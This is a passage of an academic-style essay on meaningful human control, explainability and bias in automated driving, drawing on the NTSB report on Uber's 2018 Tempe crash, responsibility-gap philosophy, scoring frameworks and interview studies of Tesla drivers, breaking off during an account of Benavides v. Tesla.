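# Meaningful human control and explainability as design requirements for automated driving systems

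## Automated driving and the three requirements

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving a road vehicle on a sustained basis. Beyond safety, regulators and researchers increasingly ask three things of an ADS: that people keep meaningful control over it, that someone can explain its decisions, and that it does not put some groups of people at greater risk than others. These demands developed in largely separate debates, but designers must address them in the same car, and sometimes in the same design decision.

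### Who does what at each level

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary engineering standard better known as J3016, provides the usual vocabulary for dividing the work of driving between person and machine. It defines the driving task as steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. The task does not include deciding where and when to go. The standard defines six levels of automation according to who performs which part of the task.

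| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | User, on request | Limited |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
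| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The last column refers to the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as only on motorways, only in daylight, or only in one mapped district of a city. Fallback is the response when something breaks or the car is about to leave that domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or the car reaches a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the failure, the car may stop in its lane or pull onto the shoulder.

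A Tesla running the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software is at level 2. It steers and sets its own speed, even on city streets, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which went on sale in Germany in 2022, is a level 3 system. In slow motorway traffic, the driver could look away but had to take over when the car signalled. Waymo's driverless taxis are at level 4. They work only within set service areas, and if something fails, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop.

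Manufacturers assign these levels according to what they intend a feature to do, and no set of tests can conclusively verify a level. SAE International adds that a feature designed for level 4 is still level 4 when a test driver supervises it in a test car. A test driver's job can therefore be to watch the vehicle constantly, even though its design gives her nothing to do.

### From sensors to steering

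ADS software traditionally works as a chain of four stages: perception, prediction, planning and control. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes one such chain in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental system.

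In the perception stage, the software combined data from a roof-mounted lidar (a laser range finder), eight radars and eleven cameras. It tracked each object it detected and classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". The prediction stage generated possible paths for the object from its past positions and a "goal" typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The planning stage started with a premapped route and changed it when a predicted path crossed the car's own. The control stage turned the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

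An end-to-end model replaces most or all of this chain with one neural network, which learns from examples of driving to turn sensor data into a planned path or into steering and speed commands. Engineers don't have to write a rule that ties the label "bicycle" to an expected path, because the network learns whatever associations improved its performance in training. Developers extend this approach in a vision-language-action model by starting with a network already trained on images and text and training it to produce driving actions. The model can therefore also produce a language trace, a short written statement of what the car is doing and why.

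After a crash, an investigator can read the labelled intermediate results of the older design. An end-to-end network's intermediate results are unlabelled numbers unless its designers add outputs that people can read. Even a fluent explanation from a language model may not give the real cause.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue where there was no crosswalk. The Uber car was approaching at about 45 mph and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its only occupant was the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The NTSB used the car's logs to reconstruct how the software had interpreted its sensor data on Herzberg.

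| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the next lane |
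| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

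The sensors detected her in good time, but the software failed to predict her path. Uber had designed it to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her speed and direction if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Each time her classification changed, the software also discarded her tracking history and started again as if she were a new object. As a result, it interpreted a woman walking steadily across four lanes' width of road as a series of objects that were either stationary or driving north.

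Uber worried about false alarms, so when an emergency called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the system waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Afterwards, it braked to its limit only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

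All this left the operator as the main safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the centre console. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

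The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely checked its video of operators at work.

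### Control, explanation and bias

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Calvert, Johnsen and George, in *Automated Vehicles*, recall that in 2015 scientists, entrepreneurs and policymakers called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The worry was that a machine would make decisions for which no person was morally responsible. *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* (2018) applied the idea to driving and kept three conditions from the weapons debate: operators make informed and conscious decisions, they know enough about the situation and about what the law allows, and they are properly trained. Drivers seemed to need this because they have to supervise an automated car, but are skilled at handling a car themselves.

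SAE International, by contrast, strongly discourages using "control" to describe who is driving. The word has different meanings in engineering, law and ordinary speech, and saying that a driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that humans have no authority left. The caution is sensible, so the adjective "meaningful" has to specify what kind of control is intended. Vasquez had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, had trained for three weeks and had completed 73 automated runs of that route. She was in control of the car in the everyday sense, but this made no difference until the last fiftieth of a second. Later accounts therefore look beyond the person in the seat to whether the system's behaviour responds to human reasons (tracking) and whether someone involved in its design or use understands both the system and their own responsibility for it (tracing).

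Writers often confuse explainability with transparency and interpretability. Transparency is how much a company discloses about its system's design, data, limits and failures. Interpretability is how far a person can follow the model's workings from input to output. Explainability is the capacity to give a particular person an account of why the vehicle did, is doing or will do something. A company could publish all its code without helping a passenger understand the vehicle's behaviour. An explanation can also satisfy the person who hears it and still be wrong, so later researchers emphasise faithful explanations, which identify what actually produced the behaviour. People can give unfaithful explanations too. Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's logs and her phone records were inconsistent with her account.

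Discriminatory bias is a systematic difference in how well or how safely a system treats people of different groups, such as children or people with darker skin. The single death in Tempe cannot establish such a difference, and NTSB found nothing to suggest that the software would have treated another person with a bicycle any better at that spot. But the crash does illustrate how bias could arise. The nearest crosswalks were 380 feet away in one direction and 2,700 feet in the other, and a brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath. A system that anticipates people on crosswalks better than people elsewhere shifts risk onto those who have to walk where crosswalks are scarce. If those people come disproportionately from one group, the result is discriminatory even if no engineer mentioned that group.

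That assumption about crosswalks is a problem under all three headings. The car's behaviour did not respond to a reason everyone involved would have endorsed, which is to avoid hitting people wherever they walk. Nobody on the road could have known about the assumption, which emerged only through logs and a federal investigation. The harm fell on one class of road user. Uber's operators told NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and the company's training prepared them for it, but Uber had not built the same expectation into the software.

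### Responsibility gaps

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when harm occurs and no one can properly be held responsible for it or for preventing it. Andreas Matthias introduced the problem in 2004 for machines that learn. He argued, roughly, that we can blame someone for an outcome only if that person had knowledge and control. A machine that keeps learning behaves in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict, so no one can fairly be blamed for what it does. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or stop holding people responsible for them.

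Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias describes only one of four gaps, the culpability gap, in which everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Their example is an avoidable crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented. A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain to one another what they did and why, like a doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a computer-aided diagnosis. A public accountability gap opens when public bodies cannot explain their decisions to citizens, for instance because private contractors wrote the software behind those decisions. The active responsibility gap concerns the duty to prevent future harm, and it opens when the people who design or use a system are unaware of that duty or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.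 Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines are the only source of these gaps, because large organisations had already divided decisions among so many people that no one could be blamed.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment over the Tempe crash in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, as reported in Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Prosecutors had originally charged her with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. Because Vasquez was held culpable, Tempe is a poor example of a pure culpability gap. It is a much better example of a gap in active responsibility, since the NTSB found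 that Uber had no corporate safety plan and had not managed a risk it should have anticipated.

Not everyone accepts that such gaps are a serious problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that we tolerate this as long as the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but reply that nobody has yet settled what counts as "reasonable precautions" for AI. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the existing concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

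The bridge argument would not have excused Uber, whatever its general merits. When the company resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had changed the radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and it had put a second operator back in the car. It had also changed the software to allow for jaywalkers, to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

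## Defining meaningful human control and testing whether anyone has it

Anyone who wants an ADS to stay under human control has to decide early what "control" means. It could mean that an operator watches the vehicle and can stop or correct it in time, or that the vehicle's behaviour responds to human reasons, whether or not anyone is near the controls. A driverless taxi that nobody is watching is not under control by the first definition, but by the second it could be under better control than a level 2 car with a licensed driver at the wheel.

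### The power to intervene

Calvert (2025) explains in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that much of the early thinking about autonomous weapons concentrated on the operator. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, for example, want a human to act as a fail-safe, to be accountable for what the weapon does, and to exercise the moral judgement that would otherwise fall to a machine. Under what they call "boxed autonomy", a person confines the system to a set area of operation. Under "denied autonomy", a person controls every critical event, and under "supervised autonomy", people monitor the system constantly and step in when necessary. Driving automation already has rough equivalents of the first and third, since an operational design domain limits where and when the system can operate, and a level 2 driver supervises it.

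The best argument for relying on an operator is that a person on the spot may recognise a situation the designers did not foresee, such as a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road. Intervention is also fairly easy to check. An inspector can see whether a car has a brake pedal and time how long drivers take to use it, but cannot tell by looking at a car whether it responds to reasons. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, also make a moral argument that a human must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. On this view, an officer who approved the weapon months earlier has not made a judgement about the people it is about to hit.

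Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that being "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful control. An operator may be able to influence only a part of the process that isn't decisive, or may have so little information that the job amounts to pressing a button when a light comes on. The operator in Tempe could brake at any time, but she could not change how the software predicted a pedestrian's path. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, add that a driver can have operational control, meaning access to the steering and brakes, without having meaningful control in an emergency. They cite takeover times of 2 to 26 seconds, and a car travelling at 100 km/h covers more than 700 metres in 26 seconds.

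A human operator with nominal control can also take the blame for a failure she had little ability to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Vasquez fits this description only in part. She was not watching the road, but it would be hard to blame her for Uber's decision to suppress emergency braking.

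Defenders of the intervention standard could say that an operator without enough time or information never had the power to intervene. That is fair, but it changes the standard, because the designer must now consider what the operator knows, how quickly she can act, and whether the machine lets her act for good reasons. Those considerations cover most of what the responsiveness standard requires. Intervention is still one way to keep a system responsive, and it is indispensable at levels 2 and 3, where the design relies on a person when the software reaches its limits. But it cannot define control for a car that has no driver.

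### Tracking

The responsiveness standard comes from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people are morally responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. This requires that the process leading to the action can respond to reasons and is the person's own, but the person's will need not be free of ordinary causes. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see that she ought to go outside and help an injured neighbour, but the phobia prevents her from acting on that reason. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) summarises the test as requiring that the process recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and cause the person to act on them in some. The ownership requirement excludes brainwashing, because a brainwashed person acts on reasons that someone else implanted. By contrast, a person who settles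 an important question by tossing a coin is responsible for the result, because she chose to rely on the coin.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to actions that people carry out through machines. If people act by means of an automated car, then the car is part of the process that has to respond to reasons. Their tracking condition therefore requires the whole system, including its operators, to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. For a car that has to avoid pedestrians, this means that two statements must be true:

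- If someone were crossing ahead, the system would register a person crossing.
- If nobody were crossing, it would not.

The car's behaviour must also change with the reasons people have in light of those facts. It should brake for the person and keep going when the road is clear. The system does not have to be infallible, and software that works with probabilities can qualify, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be.

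Because tracking concerns what a system *would* do, a good safety record cannot prove it. Many people will find this hard to accept. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that early deployments of fully automated vehicles have reduced some types of crash. If a driverless fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do, it can seem perverse to hold it back over philosophical doubts about who controls it.

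Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted every new photograph correctly, but by detecting snow, which was behind most of the wolves in its training pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Uber's assumption about crosswalks may likewise have held on most streets most of the time.

A safety record is evidence about the conditions in which a fleet has driven. A long record across many cities deserves real weight, because more varied conditions provide better evidence that the software is tracking the right things. The record is much weaker evidence about a rare situation, a new city or a new software update, and it is no evidence that anyone at the company understands *why* the record is good. The objection is right that control is no substitute for safety, so a designer has to demonstrate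 both.

Either better software or different roads could satisfy tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot interact safely with cyclists and pedestrians might still be under meaningful human control on roads that keep it away from them, for instance with separate lanes.

### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons but does not specify whose. For automated driving, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the system to obey all the traffic rules set by public authorities and to follow some of the unwritten conventions between road users, though perhaps not an individual driver's own interpretation of them. They also accept that, as a result of this openness, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it, because it responds to her reasons. By the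 same logic, a company could have meaningful human control over cars it had deliberately programmed to bully cyclists, so such control, though necessary for an acceptable system, does not guarantee one.

Veluwenkamp credits Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio with the proximity scale, which orders these reasons by how closely they bear on a particular piece of behaviour. When a car steers right, the driver's intention to leave the motorway is a proximal reason, simple and close in time to the manoeuvre. Her plan to get home is more distal, and her wish to be rested for work the next day is more distal still. Calvert puts the values and norms of society at the distal end. In *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), tracking applies to much the same range of reasons, from moral and strategic to tactical and operational. For example, if a driver wants to change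 lanes smoothly, the car should do so in a way she considers smooth.

The scale helps to explain what went wrong in 2016, when a Tesla in automated mode failed to recognise a white lorry crossing its path and the driver died. The car responded to his proximal reasons, since it would have slowed if he had braked. But he also wanted to arrive alive, and the car could not act on this more distal reason once it had missed the lorry. It also could not detect that he was in no position to intervene. If it had, it might have slowed down and stopped earlier. Better automation could therefore have given him more meaningful control, even though he would have done less of the driving.

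A reason's position on the scale does not by itself determine its priority. One simple rule is for the car to act on the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. A driver could then steer as she liked until her steering endangered her own plan to get home safely, or broke the law. But if the law requires drivers to help at the scene of an accident, a car following this rule might disconnect the steering wheel and pull over at a wreck, whatever the tired driver wanted. Some people would welcome this and others would be appalled. The scale makes their disagreement easier to state, but legislators or designers still have to settle it before anyone can write the planning software.

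Veluwenkamp points out that the word "reason" is also ambiguous. A motivating reason is the belief and desire that lead someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. The two differ when people make mistakes. A driver who wants to overtake and believes that the next lane is empty has a motivating reason to pull out, but if a motorcyclist is in that lane, she has a strong normative reason not to. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory depends on them. A drug addict has motivating reasons to take the drug, because she craves it and believes it will satisfy her cravings. She lacks control because she cannot respond to the facts that count against taking it.

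This seems right, and it means that a car can be under meaningful human control without obeying its driver. It also makes the designer's job harder, because a car can infer a driver's intentions from the steering wheel, but no sensor can settle people's disagreements about what the facts give them reason to do. Designers will have to use stand-ins, such as traffic law and agreed safety margins, which will sometimes be wrong.

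Veluwenkamp sees a further difficulty if everyone has the same normative reasons, as many versions of consequentialism hold. If we all have the same reason to minimise harm, a car that responds to that reason is responding to the passenger, the engineer and the regulator at once, so tracking cannot help identify which of them is responsible. The difficulty is smaller if tracking only has to establish that the system responds to human reasons, and tracing is used to find the responsible person.

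### Tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink, knowing that he would drive. With automated systems, responsibility can trace back to someone other than the driver. The tracing condition in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to be in a position to understand what the system can do and how it may affect the world, and to understand that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for those effects. This person need not be in the vehicle, or even at work, when the harm occurs.

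Aviation offers a precedent. Before taking off, a pilot should check whether the aircraft's systems will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency. She cannot check everything herself, so she relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them did the job badly, that person may be responsible for an accident instead of the pilot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have a duty to build systems that users can realistically check.

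The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a weapon whose programmers know its limits well but assume that the commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have too little training. Nobody intends to misuse it, and the programmers and commanders together know everything they need to, but there is still a responsibility gap. The equivalent on the road is a manufacturer that knows its system's limits and uses its terms and conditions to make the driver responsible, and a driver who accepts this but overestimates the car.

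Some philosophers deny that technology creates the responsibility gaps that meaningful human control is meant to close. Veluwenkamp lists Thomas Simpson, Vincent Müller and Daniel Tigard among them. Simpson and Müller, who made the comparison with collapsed bridges, argue that the crucial moral question is whether a technology distributes risk fairly, not whether someone is responsible for each death. Tigard argues that our ordinary ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Calvert and colleagues cite John Danaher for the more radical possibility that human responsibility is not required at all. They reply that the world does not currently work that way, which is true but does not show that human responsibility should remain a requirement.

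Tracing is meant to prevent harm as well as to assign blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want there always to be people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. Even if Simpson and Müller are right that nobody is to blame when a carefully built car kills someone, somebody still had to decide that the precautions were adequate and the risks fair, and that person needed to understand the car and take the decision seriously. The dispute about responsibility gaps therefore affects the case for using tracing to find culprits but not the case for using it to prevent crashes, which matters more to a designer.

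### Four properties to design for

A more practical complaint is that the concept is too vague for any system to fail to meet it. Calvert quotes Merel Ekelhof's remark that "abstract concepts are of little use" if they ignore the context in which people apply them, and he agrees that it has been unclear how to apply the theory. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) try to fill this gap with four properties that a system should have.

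The system needs an explicit *moral operational design domain*. This specifies not only the conditions in which a car can drive but also those in which it ought to, and the values it should respect there, such as avoiding crashes, saving time and giving older people more independence. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a hammer, which can be used as a weapon but shouldn't be. They admit that the domain's boundaries will stay blurred, because people disagree about values and some values are hard to measure. Writing the boundaries down is still useful. If Uber had been required to state whether its car should drive on streets where people cross away from crosswalks, someone might have noticed that the software was not ready to do so.

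People and software also need *compatible representations* of the situation and of each other's limits. The most dangerous mismatch occurs when the driver thinks the car is driving but the software treats the driver as being in control. Designers have to decide how much the software should represent about people outside the car. A pedestrian's position and path may be enough, or the software may also need her height, age and likely intentions.

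The third property concerns *ability and authority*. Drawing on work by Frank Flemisch, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a person's ability to control the system should be at least as great as her authority over it, and her authority at least as great as her responsibility for it. A driver who may take over at any moment has full authority. If the car warns her only at the last second, or if months of automated driving have eroded her skills, her ability no longer matches that authority. Only humans can have responsibility, so a person must be responsible for whatever the software does, even when the software has ability and authority of its own.

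Finally, there must be *explicit links* between what the software does and people who are aware of their responsibility. Anyone making a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. An investigator should later be able to trace an outcome back to the human decisions that led to it, so companies have to record those decisions. This is difficult because many people and many interacting devices contribute to a single manoeuvre. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement goes beyond the original tracing condition, but they think it necessary because otherwise nobody could inspect whether a system satisfies tracing. An explanation of the car's behaviour can help to establish these links, but it does not give anyone the authority to act on it.

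These properties partly answer the charge of vagueness. According to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a system that completely lacks any one of them is not under meaningful human control, but having all of them does not guarantee such control. Each property comes in degrees, and the researchers leave how much is enough to be decided case by case.

However, a test that fails only cars completely lacking one of the properties is easy to pass. One of the framework's examples is a car that can normally finish a whole trip by itself, and whose maker advertises this ability. The driver has to supervise throughout, but the car does not check that she does. When it needs help, it shows a message and sounds a loud alarm. This car has every property to some degree, since the driver can steer and brake, knows the rules and gets a warning. It does badly on the ordering of ability, authority and responsibility,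 because it leaves her responsible at every moment for a task that people perform poorly over long periods. That ordering is the most useful part of the framework for an assessor who wants to be able to fail a car.

### The evaluation cascade

Putting numbers on the concept is another way to make it testable. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, set out to help manufacturers and licensing authorities to trace human control through the components of a vehicle and its driver. Their evaluation cascade is a scorecard for tracing. An assessor considers everyone who might have some control over the system, such as the driver and the engineers, and gives each of them a score from 0 to 5 on four aspects:

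- exerting operational control over the vehicle
- being involved as a human in that control
- understanding the system and being able to use it
- understanding one's own moral responsibility for it

Only the best score on each aspect counts, on the grounds that if one person performs perfectly, it matters less how the others do. The assessor then works down the list and carries forward the lowest of these best scores so far. Best scores of 5, 3, 4 and 2 would give running scores of 5, 3, 3 and 2. The minimum is carried down because each aspect depends on the ones before it. There is little point in asking how well the responsible human understands the car if no human is involved.

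The published example is a dual-mode car, which a person can either drive or hand over to the automation. It scored 5 for operational control and 4 for human involvement, but only 2 for understanding and 2 for responsibility, so its final score was 2 out of 5. The car lacked a person with a thorough grasp of how the system would behave in practice. The final score is less informative about responsibility because it is a running minimum. Once understanding had lowered it to 2, even a 5 for responsibility would not have raised it. Anyone who uses the cascade should therefore keep the individual scores as well as the final one.

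Calvert later describes the result as a score for the presence of meaningful human control over a system. This is too generous, because the cascade covers tracing but not tracking. A car could score 5 out of 5 and still fail to anticipate pedestrians away from crosswalks, if an engineer knew about the problem and accepted responsibility for it.

### Two people who pass together

The cascade has a more serious flaw. Suppose a driver feels fully responsible for her car but barely understands its automation, while an engineer at the manufacturer understands the automation perfectly but regards crashes as the driver's problem.

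| Aspect | Driver | Engineer | Best score | Running minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Human involvement | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Understanding of the system | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Understanding of own responsibility | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The result is a perfect 5, but tracing requires one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility, and here no one understands both. The same problem arises in the case of the programmers and the commanders, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count as a responsibility gap.

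The error is that the assessor picks the best score on each aspect before taking the minimum, which combines two inadequate people into one ideal controller. The remedy is to take the lower of each person's scores for understanding and responsibility, and then choose the best person's result. The driver's lower score is 1 and so is the engineer's, so the final result falls from 5 to 1. Operational control and human involvement can stay as they are, because the person who understands the car does not also have to be the one at the wheel.

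The published cascade's result is an upper limit on the corrected one, because nobody can score higher on an aspect than the best score for that aspect. An assessor who accepts the individual scores can therefore trust a low result, such as the dual-mode car's 2, but can trust a high result only if the same person earned the top marks for both understanding and responsibility.

The original method can reasonably treat the driver and the engineer as a team if the engineer's knowledge reaches the driver, through training or a well-designed display. But the driver then understands the car better, so her own score should go up. If the knowledge never reaches her, it will not help her prevent a crash, and the engineer who has it sees no reason to act.

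Applying the four properties would have shown that the driver has more responsibility than ability, and that the engineer makes decisions that affect people's safety without recognising any responsibility for them.

### Testing with drivers and software

The scores in a cascade are an assessor's judgements, so evidence from people who use these systems would help. George and colleagues say that methods for collecting it are still underdeveloped, and they propose combining questionnaires with measurements of behaviour. They put 24 drivers in a simulator with partial automation that sometimes steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. After each trial, the drivers rated statements from 1 to 10. The statement about having "sufficient control" corresponded to ability and authority, and the one about feeling responsible corresponded to the link between the system's actions and a responsible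 person. Three statements about mutual understanding and shared goals corresponded to compatible representations. The simulator also recorded how hard the driver and the automation pulled against each other on the steering wheel. The harder they pulled, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them.

That correlation is encouraging for the method because it connects an opinion with something a car can measure while moving. The participants were all between 23 and 36 and came from the student and research community in Delft, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary. None of the statements covered the moral operational design domain. Any questionnaire of this kind is also limited, since a driver can feel in control of a car that is about to do something she does not expect.

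Tracking needs a different test: changing the relevant reasons and observing whether the behaviour changes too. *CARE Drive* (2026) applies this test to driving models that process images and language, checking whether their decisions respond systematically to explicit human reasons. This method comes closer to Nozick's conditions than counting accident-free miles does, although a model could respond well to the reasons in the test and badly to others.

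The obvious next step for tracing is to question other people as well as the driver. George and colleagues deliberately studied only the driver. An assessor who did the same would miss the engineer in the constructed case, who knows exactly what the car will do but thinks someone else is responsible for it.

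## Designing for a driver who must supervise or take over

Level 2 and level 3 cars both rely on the driver when the software reaches its limits. A level 2 driver must supervise throughout because the car may make a mistake without warning, while a level 3 driver only has to respond to the car's signal to take over.

*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025), which reports on a workshop with 11 experts from research, industry and government, describes the level 3 driver as someone who must stay vigilant and be ready to take over at all times, but that is the level 2 driver's role. A designer who confuses the two levels will build the wrong safeguards. A level 2 car has to check that the driver is paying attention to the road, while a level 3 car has to check that she is awake, in her seat and able to notice a signal.

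Even taking over on request, the lighter job, is hard at speed. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for level 3 lane-keeping systems, gives a driver ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop by itself. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in that time. The driver has to put down whatever they are holding, look up, work out what is wrong and choose what to do. A level 3 system therefore has to detect trouble from a long way off or handle it without the driver.

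### Why drivers stop watching

Supervising a car that nearly always drives well is dull, and people are bad at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation," in which automating the routine work leaves operators bored and out of practice but still needed in an emergency.

*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how drivers supervise automation in daily use. It analyses 99 of 103 interviews with Tesla drivers, leaving out those in German. The drivers used two level 2 systems: Autopilot, and a test version of Full Self-Driving called FSD Beta, which also made turns on city streets. Twenty-eight drivers mentioned the difference between the systems when discussing their readiness to take over, and 26 did when discussing their alertness. These drivers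 generally reported relaxing with Autopilot and staying on guard with FSD Beta, which they trusted less.

So drivers gave less supervision to the system that seemed more reliable. This is a problem for engineers improving a level 2 car, because each mistake they remove makes the driver less ready for the ones that remain. Some drivers said Autopilot made them more attentive, because they could look further ahead instead of keeping the car centred in its lane. That is plausible for some people some of the time, but these drivers were judging their own attention.

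Knowing the rules didn't guarantee that drivers followed them. Drivers who discussed responsibility accepted that it was theirs, and 39 of the 99 mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel. Others relied on the weight of one hand to trigger the sensor, and one jiggled the wheel whenever a prompt appeared. These figures count how many people raised a subject, so they don't measure how common a habit is. The researchers also recruited through online Tesla groups, and Tesla had picked FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores, so the sample may be more enthusiastic and more careful than most owners.

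Suryana and colleagues tested drivers' knowledge by asking about Tesla's instructions to stay alert and hold the wheel. Tracing requires someone to understand what the car can do, and this is a weak test of it because a driver can recite the instructions without knowing when the car will fail to brake.

A feeling of safety is also a poor guide. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same interviews, reports 26 remarks in which drivers described the car's braking as safe. In seven of them, the car had not braked as the driver wanted. Two drivers said they felt safe because they could quickly override the car, which is reasonable as long as they are watching.

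The eleven experts at the 2025 workshop worried about overtrust and loss of skill too, and about mode confusion, in which the driver does not know which tasks the car is currently performing. Their broad agreement is good evidence of what practitioners fear, but it does not show how often these problems occur on the road.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing by it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was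 seriously injured.

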